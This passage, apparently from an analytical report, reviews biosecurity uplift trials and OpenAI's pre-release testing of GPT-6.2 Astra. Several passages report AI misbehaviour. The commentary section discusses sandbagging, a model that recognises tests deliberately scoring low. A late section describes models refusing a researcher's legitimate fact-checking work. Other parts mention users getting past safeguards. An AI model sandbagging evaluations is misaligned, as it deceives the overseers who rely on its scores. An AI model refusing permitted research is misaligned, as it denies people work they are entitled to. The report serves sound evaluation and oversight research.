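Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, since novices with models beat even the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. The participants' access to the web, which the models lacked, may also explain the result. The exam's questions are public, and a few participants found them online.

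Because of the gap between people and models, uplift could grow even if the models didn't improve, as long as people became better at using them or learned when to trust them. A better model might also help less than its score suggests. *ChatBench* (2025), which compared people and models on ordinary benchmark questions, found that a large gap between two models could shrink considerably once people were using them. A model's accuracy on a question also correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.27) with how much it improved people's answers. The models in the Scale AI study date from the first half of 2025, and later models score much higher on VCT, but those scores alone are not enough to determine the new uplift.

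### Limits of the study

The study's most important limitation is its small number of participants. Ten people produced all the answers on six of the eight sets. Asking them more questions would give a more precise estimate of how much models help those ten, but not of how much models would help other novices.

The researchers also added Claude Opus 4 to the available models after Anthropic released it about halfway through the study, because real users could have switched to it. The change is a minor problem, since only 11% of participants used the new model and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results.

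The lack of blinding is more serious. Nobody can give participants a convincing fake language model, so they all knew which condition they were in. The ten who alternated between conditions also knew what help they were missing when they worked without a model. After each task without one, the researchers asked which obstacles a model might have helped with, which may have reinforced participants' belief that working without one was hopeless. Anyone who stopped making progress could finish early, and a discouraged participant would probably stop sooner.

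Pay could have added to this effect. McCaslin and colleagues warn that incentives can change performance dramatically, and that bonuses tempt people in a control group to use AI secretly. Most participants on the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a baffling question. A determined attacker without a model might score higher than 5% on VCT, which would make the uplift smaller.

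Participants who found public questions online could have scored higher both with and without models. This would probably make the uplift look smaller, because people without models had more to gain from finding an answer. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early for this reason. They continued with LAB-Bench, where participants could find fewer of the questions, and asked people not to look at the answers. The private sets, such as HPCT, did not have this problem and also showed large gains.

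The study's claim about safeguards is weaker than its claim about uplift. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. A language model produced this figure from participants' notes, and anyone who didn't mention the subject counted as having no difficulty. The questions also came from benchmarks that mostly avoid the most hazardous material, so developers may have intended their models to answer many of them. The figure does not show how often the same people could have got help with something clearly dangerous.

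Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about expertise, at least for questions that someone else has already framed. They give much less support for the claim about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study had to handle a sample or keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues also found no significant benefit on the main sequence of laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial.

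## The Active Site trial: novices working in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, one of which was keeping human cells alive. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, wanted to know whether models that outscored virologists on VCT would also help beginners in a real laboratory. Their study is the largest public one on that question; the Los Alamos pilot had ten participants.

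### Eight weeks without a teacher

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields, so many knew some biology. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August and offered 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The trial then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety filters. Staff blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, and neither group could message outside experts. Four people in the internet-only group later reported occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

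These were the five tasks:

- Micropipetting, which means measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
- Cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing.
- Molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA.
- Virus production, in which cells make a harmless virus.
- RNA quantification, which means measuring how much of a particular RNA (a molecule related to DNA) is in a sample.

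The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three tasks in the core sequence: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production.

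Participants knew which group they were in, as they did in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, but the people who assessed their work did not. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples before testing. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, they lowered the pass mark for virus production because the small supplies they had provided made the original mark unrealistic.

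### A harmless virus as a stand-in

The virus was an adeno-associated virus (AAV), which does not cause disease and cannot copy itself without help. Hong and colleagues also kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried the product of one task into the next, and supplied the DNA for virus production themselves.

The stand-in keeps much of what makes this work hard for a beginner. Growing cells without contamination, judging by eye whether they are healthy, and planning work over several days are similar problems whichever virus someone is making. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of forecasters and experts about the trial. Most respondents thought that success at these tasks would be strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus, but this is opinion, and nobody could responsibly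 test it on novices.

AAV is also generally simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. Someone who produced AAV might therefore still fail with a harder virus. Failing to make AAV is more informative, because a person who could not make it in a well-equipped laboratory would probably not have made anything harder there in the same eight weeks.

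The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others, so its completion rate doesn't estimate an attacker's chances of success. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked alone to a deadline and could not study between sessions, while a determined attacker might have months and a partner. Because the trial used a harmless virus, it also couldn't test whether a model would have refused to help with a dangerous one.

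### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The risk ratio is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} = \frac{0.0519}{0.0658} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the bottom of that range, models would have cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters. At the top, they would have multiplied it by more than two and a half.

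The outcome depended partly on whether the same people happened to succeed at the two hardest core tasks. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 completed cloning, but four did both. In the internet group, nine produced the virus and 14 completed cloning, and five did both. A slightly different overlap would have reversed the main result.

The absolute difference is more conclusive. The model group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Hong and colleagues had planned for an increase of more than 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with this result. But the trial cannot exclude an increase of 6.9 points, which would have roughly doubled the completion rate.

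### Statistical power

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power.

The tasks were much harder than the pilot work had suggested, so there were too few successes to compare. If models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. By the usual approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

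A study can also gain statistical power by using an easier task. Differences are easier to detect when success rates are near 50%, which is why cell culture gave clearer results than the full sequence. But an easier task measures less directly whether someone could do the whole job.

Most experts had expected the tasks to be easier and the models more helpful. Parry and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the completion rates before they knew the results:

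| | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate predictions, even about novices without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn, or underestimated the effect of having no teacher. There were only 17 virologists, so their larger errors could also be partly due to chance.

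After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate covered both laboratory accidents and attacks. That small change seems about right for a trial that surprised people but had few successes.

### Results on single tasks

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though all the intervals include 1:

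| | With models | Internet alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Cell culture gives the best evidence of a benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant (p = 0.025).

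Hong and colleagues write that access to models "did improve" performance on this task, which is a little too strong. They tested only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would have given a p-value roughly twice as large. They also did not correct for testing four tasks separately. Still, a real benefit is more likely than not, because the success rate, the speed and the number of attempts all favour the model group.

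Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effect sizes are. The model uses evidence about each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it accounts for differences in ability between participants. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in this range if the model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that access helps at all is about 86%.

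The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the estimate depends more on the results from single tasks than on the direct comparison. That weighting is reasonable if models help about equally with every task, but they seem to have helped with cell culture and not with cloning. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew successes were scarce. The estimate of 1.4 is a fair best guess for mid-2025 models, but it is much less reliable than a result from a planned comparison.

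Participants with models also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the group without models on every step except the final step of cloning.

A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a group that leads early tends to stay ahead. When Hong and colleagues analysed each task as a whole, the probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96%.

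Some early steps also required little skill. For example, asking for materials counted as progress even if they were the wrong ones. In the cloning task, people with access to models made their first request sooner, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates. The models may have given people the confidence to start without improving their choice of materials.

### The recount of the cloning task

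Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. Their reanalysis, published in November 2026, concentrates on cloning, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting work at the bench. Those choices can be made entirely on a computer, without manual skill.

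In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces, and 12 of them went on to complete the task. That is a success rate of 21%, which seemed to show that most people failed because of their bench work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked what each person had used in their last attempt:

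| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Originally counted as requesting the right pieces | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice about the earlier choice.

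Rodriguez and colleagues caution that nobody can know whether the people who used the wrong pieces or method would have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able in general, and so better at bench work too.

Counting only the last attempt could also inflate the figure. Someone might have started with the right pieces, failed because of poor technique, blamed the pieces and switched to the wrong ones, which people who succeeded had no reason to do. The recount would put that person among those who chose wrongly, even though poor technique caused the first failure.

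If better advice had led all 60 people in the model group who requested materials to use the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with the 18% who succeeded with the internet alone. This rough estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as skilled at lab work as those who chose correctly.

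Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. For novices, who often don't know which details to include, better handling of such questions could matter as much as avoiding those mistakes. The researchers expect that a new trial might find more uplift. Better advice is a reason to expect more success in the laboratory, but no novices have repeated the task with the newer models.

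### A lasting barrier or weak models

The trial revived the dispute over tacit knowledge. If the need for such knowledge is a lasting barrier, most novices would be unable to do the work even with perfect written advice. The alternative is that the 2025 models gave too much bad advice.

The recount is good evidence for a lasting barrier, because 17 of the 29 people who had the right pieces and a suitable method still failed. Bad advice about later steps may explain some of these failures, but poor technique probably explains many. Romero-Severson and colleagues also consider skill, more than knowledge, to be the main obstacle for untrained people in many biological tasks. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit on computer tasks, where novices only had to answer questions.

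Participants' opinions also fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better by watching someone work than by reading text. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them increasingly believed that they were missing out.

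Trained scientists may face a similar limit. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. This finding is only loosely relevant to novices, because trained scientists already have the basic skills and may have less to gain.

The best evidence against a lasting barrier comes from the novices who worked without models. Cell culture seems to be a clear case of a skill that people learn from a teacher, yet 55% of the internet group learned it in eight weeks from websites and videos. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than they had anticipated, although the simulation they used to plan the trial assumed 53%. Cell culture was also the task with the clearest sign that models helped, which is the opposite of what one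 would expect if models could not help with tacit skills.

Jia and colleagues argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
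| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

The trial's results broadly match this table. After at most eight weeks, about four in five people could pipette accurately and more than half could grow cells, but fewer than one in five completed any of the longer procedures. The low completion rates may therefore partly reflect the deadline. An eight-week trial can't distinguish a barrier that novices would overcome with six months of practice from one they would never overcome.

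Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgement is an obstacle for novices. Current models have not fully replaced that judgement, since even the best agents that Reilly and colleagues tested rarely chose the right next experiment. But Jia and colleagues' case depends on the claim that someone could cause serious harm with only basic skills. The two sides disagree mainly about this claim, which is hard to settle in public because detailed evidence for it would itself be hazardous.

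A third explanation is that participants used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of unhealthy cells can show more than a beginner's description. However, people who uploaded more pictures or exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Poor use could still be the explanation, because people may have turned to the models most when they were struggling.

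The evidence suggests that both obstacles were present in 2025. Bad advice stopped about half of the 60 people who requested materials for cloning, or at least left their last attempt with no chance of success, and most of the others still failed. Newer models should reduce the first problem. How far they would also reduce the later failures depends on how many came from poor manual technique and how many from further bad advice that a better model would have avoided. A trial could help separate these causes by giving a third group a human expert who answered only in writing. If those novices also failed, bad advice could not be the main reason.

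### Other trials and the next ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a less reassuring conclusion from its own laboratory work. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, novices in the institute's internal studies have completed difficult laboratory work with a model's help. The institute also found models considerably more helpful than experts with PhDs at troubleshooting experiments.

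The institute's findings are compatible with Active Site's. Some novices with models also completed the core sequence in Active Site's trial, but so did some without, so a novice's success does not by itself show that the model was the reason. The institute's findings do count against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument, that novices could not do such work at all.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of comparable size with newer models. Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of participants using models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before the recount, which is a reason to expect somewhat higher success rates. They also said that if a repeat found 25% succeeding with models and 5% without, they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

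Active Site plans to repeat the trial as models improve. *Active Site*, a page by the research training programme MATS, lists other topics the group is considering studying: AI help for experts, biological design software and AI-directed laboratory automation. Studies of experts would fill an important gap, because people who already have the manual skills may gain more from good advice than novices do. But experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

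In its lessons from the trial, the evaluation group METR (2026) recommends running such studies about every six months. METR researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Staff time was a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an extra model in the same trial would add little to the total.

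METR also warns that a trial can understate what a model makes possible in the real world. Participants may need longer than the trial lasts to learn to use a model well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. A trial that finds little effect therefore shouldn't be the only basis for judging a model safe.

Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, far less time than a trial takes. METR proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check what the benchmark scores mean. If a later trial revealed a problem, a developer could then tighten the model's safeguards, but not on copies that people had already downloaded.

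## GPT-6.2 Astra: how test results were used before a release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it. That was too little time to run a trial like Active Site's, so the evidence about the model's biological risk came mainly from benchmarks and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol as a more efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI published its safety report on both models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the day of the release.

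### An outside test in under three weeks

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio had only a week of access to GPT-5.5 in April.

The early findings were useful because OpenAI would have had only four days to fix a problem first reported on 13 November. Testing exposed a weakness in an early version's refusals, and OpenAI corrected it before release.

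OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio also follows written principles that build on AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments. An outside tester still has to trust the developer that it is testing the version users will get. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers an OpenAI model from June, says the tested version "was stated to be the representative launch candidate".

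### Testing with and without safeguards

OpenAI protects its models in two main ways. It trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs separate filters that block hazardous ones. SecureBio tested versions of Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different protections:

| Version | Trained to refuse | Filters on | What the results indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Railfree" (never released) | No | No | What the model is able to do |
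| Filters off | Yes | No | How well the model's own refusals work |
| Full safeguards | Yes | Yes | What an ordinary user can reach |

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 sensitive questions correctly, and its safeguards block 90 of the 100 at random. A user would get about six correct answers. Someone who tested the model only with its safeguards on might conclude that it knew very little, and so badly underestimate what users could get from it if the safeguards failed. Testing it only without safeguards would exaggerate what the public could get from it.

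The model is worth testing separately with its filters off because a developer may disable them for trusted customers, and other users may find ways past them. The model's own refusals are then the only protection left. A test with the filters on can't show whether those refusals work, because the filters may block a request before the model can refuse it.

Test results can also be affected by the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran capability tests at the maximum setting to get an upper bound on what the model could do. It ran general safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest setting it offers, to reflect what most people use.

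### Mixed results on the benchmarks

With its filters off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on both versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). On the original test, three points is about ten of the 322 questions. The four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested scored from about 59% to 62%, so the gain over GPT-6 Astra was no larger than the spread among those four versions.

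Astra also improved modestly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It did worse than before on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine methods, and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio judged the changes mixed, with no "distinct step change in biological capabilities".

That judgement fits the scores, but the pattern is a little less reassuring than "mixed" suggests, because Astra improved on the two tests closest to misuse and did worse on the most routine one. Averaging the four scores would hide this.

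GPT-5.6 Sol had been a clearer advance. It beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks, and it scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5.

SecureBio also gave the railfree version of Astra the ReproBAIT tasks, in which an agent rebuilds a biological software tool from a published paper. The rebuilt tools reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the originals' performance. These figures need the same caution as GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup table did.

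Virologists at SecureBio also questioned the model by hand, which can reveal things that a fixed test can't. SecureBio's biologists reported "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks" from GPT-5.6 Sol, although the model's judgement was limited enough that people still had to guide it. No control group worked without the model, so this is informed opinion rather than a measurement. It is still useful because the large public trials have studied novices and provide little evidence of how much a model helps people who are already skilled.

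### Predicting experiments and inventing methods

The system card describes three newer tests, all of which OpenAI calls exploratory. Turner, a data scientist who works on biosecurity, reproduces the card's descriptions. The tests use harmless material to assess judgement, originality and the ability to manage a long project, which troubleshooting questions mostly don't cover.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported it. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics who had done the experiments in 2025 or 2026, so the model can't have memorised the results. The test can use any ordinary experiment, so it needs no hazardous content.

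A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0.64 if it did not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster must score lower.

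With 21 results, luck has a large effect. If each result tested one hypothesis, someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. Scientists also tend to test ideas they expect to work. If 15 of the 21 hypotheses were right, a model that always predicted success would score 71% without understanding any of the experiments. Bio-Probe can help OpenAI explore the question, but a release decision should not depend on it.

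In EUREKA-Bench, a model must invent a new computational method for a prediction problem in biology, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. EUREKA-Bench scores how well the method predicts held-out results and separately scores its novelty. Both scores are necessary because a model could do well on accuracy by reusing a standard method, or on novelty by proposing a strange one that doesn't work.

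OpenAI uses EUREKA-Bench because scientific creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody anticipated. The test is an unusually distant proxy for that risk. A model that is good at inventing prediction methods may not be good at thinking of threats, and most of what the test rewards is useful in ordinary biology research.

### Simulated laboratory work

Sequitur Research built the third test, which measures how much of a laboratory project Astra can carry out alone. In a simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data with no human guidance after the start.

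The simulation comes closer to a whole project than ABC-Bench, whose tasks each cover a single step with a clear goal. But a simulator can include only the failures its designers thought of, and the novices in the Active Site trial often failed at tasks that are hard to simulate, such as sterile technique. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have. A high score would therefore show what the model might do in one of the best laboratories.

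OpenAI has not set a threshold for concern on this test. That is honest for a new test, but it means even a very high score would not automatically change the model's risk level.

OpenAI also tried an exercise without harmless substitutes. Two leading experts in pandemic science used the railfree model in a secure setting to see whether simple, open-ended prompts would produce sensitive ideas about biological threats. They imitated an attacker without specialist knowledge who was looking for something to pursue. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Details could have drawn attention to harmful ideas, even if the model had produced only a few.

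### From a score to a risk level

OpenAI classifies models under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. It describes the framework as a guide for identifying advances in capability and planning responses. The relevant levels are High and Critical, which is the higher of the two. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

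The GPT-6.2 card groups its biological tests by purpose. Some assess whether a model is High, some whether it is Critical, and some are only for information. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a related model, lists some of these tests, including TroubleshootingBench, the free-text version of ProtocolQA, virology troubleshooting questions, and newer tasks such as predicting how a protein will function.

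OpenAI can compare a score with a warning threshold, such as the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench, but people must then consider the results together to decide the model's capability level. That level determines how much protection the model needs. In a cybersecurity case, OpenAI used expert assessments as well as its internal tests to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability.

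OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models met the High threshold for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the results as a slight fall on the tests for High and a small net gain on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label in biology, but is not confident that they don't.

His main worry is that the scores may be too low. According to the system card, Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do worse on it, which researchers call sandbagging. There is no direct evidence that Astra did this on the biology tests, and scores often fall slightly from one model to the next. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't solve the problem, because the model could still do worse on purpose. Sandbagging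 would mainly undermine low scores, which developers would use to show that a model is safe.

### Safeguards as a precaution

In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected some of the company's coming models to reach High in biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, it treated the reasoning version as High. It said this was a precaution and that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, preserved the wording.

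Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require its "ASL-3" protections, so it released the model with them. The tests behind that decision included uplift trials, questioning by experts and LAB-Bench.

This reverses the usual burden of proof. A developer no longer needs evidence that a model is dangerous before protecting it, only a lack of good evidence that it is safe. Some simple arithmetic shows why this can be sensible. Let $p$ be the chance that the unprotected model would give dangerous help, $H$ the expected harm if it would, $r$ the share of that harm that safeguards prevent, and $C$ their cost, including the cost to researchers whose legitimate questions go unanswered. Safeguards are worthwhile when

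$$p\,r\,H > C \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{rH}$$

If the harm is 1,000, the share prevented is 0.5 and the cost is 10 (all invented values), the threshold is 10/(1,000 × 0.5), or 2%. A developer who thought there was a 5% chance of danger should add the safeguards, even though the model would probably be harmless without them. Benchmarks can help with this decision without measuring risk precisely, because the developer only needs to know whether the chance of danger is clearly below 2%.

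Deciding whether to release the protected model is harder. In the same example, the remaining expected harm is

$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 1{,}000 = 25$$

and the developer has to judge whether the model's benefits justify it. For that, the actual size of the harm matters, and no benchmark score provides it. Yet OpenAI did make a claim of this kind for GPT-5.6, saying that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

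### Whether the scores measure risk at all

Epoch AI objected in its 2025 review of these tests that a high benchmark score doesn't show how much a model would help a real attacker. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers to examine how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Such an estimate would have to include attackers' intentions, skills and materials, which a VCT score doesn't measure.

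OpenAI argues in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that severe harm requires "a chain of successful steps", and that safeguards can put barriers at several points along the chain. These include the model's training, checks that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, and systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. On this view, the developer doesn't have to turn a test score into a probability of attack, or know exactly how dangerous the model is, as long as an attacker would have to get past several barriers.

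The extra barriers help more if they fail independently. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 10% could when they tend to miss the same requests. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, which is a sensible way to look for shared weaknesses.

Safeguards can also be weaker than precaution seems to require. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI may consider some of those prompts acceptable, and Sol's answers to them may not have been very useful, but classifying a model as High evidently doesn't guarantee that it will refuse nearly everything outside experts consider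 hazardous.

Precaution also hinders the people who study these risks. Turner tried to use AI agents to fact-check his review, but so many models refused to work on the subject that he gave up and did it himself. Putting safeguards on every model that might be dangerous will keep blocking researchers like him unless developers find a reliable way to recognise legitimate users.

The scores do not estimate risk, as the critics say, but the developers are right that waiting for such an estimate would be reckless. Even the best direct evidence becomes outdated quickly, as Rodriguez and colleagues showed for the Active Site trial. The developers' argument is weakest on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, because they most need a numerical estimate there and the tests can't provide one.

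### What the public gets to see

Outsiders who want to check this reasoning see only part of the evidence. In its brief on reporting tiers, the Frontier Model Forum recommends sorting information about biological tests by who should receive it:

| Tier | Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Selected researchers, government agencies, other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
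| Private | The developer and, where they need it, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

An item's tier can change depending on the results. For example, developers would normally name the model they tested, but not if that would direct attackers to a serious weakness. Information about a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio's public summary of its work on Astra appeared on 2 December, about two weeks after the release and well after OpenAI's correction.

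Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, for instance with extra training or tools. There was no consensus, and the brief puts these details in the middle tier. Publishing them matters because a low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try very hard to bring it out. As a compromise, the brief suggests that a developer could publish the number of hours it spent.

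The middle tier also contains the material outsiders would most need to settle the dispute about risk. A proxy score means little without an explanation of how it relates to the dangerous ability, and that explanation is part of the detailed interpretation that only trusted networks see. Without the full threat model, outsiders cannot check whether the tests cover the steps where an attacker would most need help. They also cannot look for errors in private answer keys or repeat SecureBio's tests on the railfree model, which OpenAI never released.

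There are good reasons to keep most of this private. An independent tester can partly make up for that by examining the evidence and publishing its own conclusions, as SecureBio did. But readers then have to trust SecureBio's judgement as well as OpenAI's, and SecureBio can test only what OpenAI gives it.

Some experts cited in the brief think developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Evidence for such a claim is less likely to help an attacker, and the public has more reason to want it checked. OpenAI implicitly made such a claim when it rated Astra High in biology, since that rating implied the model was not Critical. The two pandemic experts' verdict supports the claim, but outsiders can't tell whether Astra produced nothing of concern or only fell short of what leading specialists would find original.
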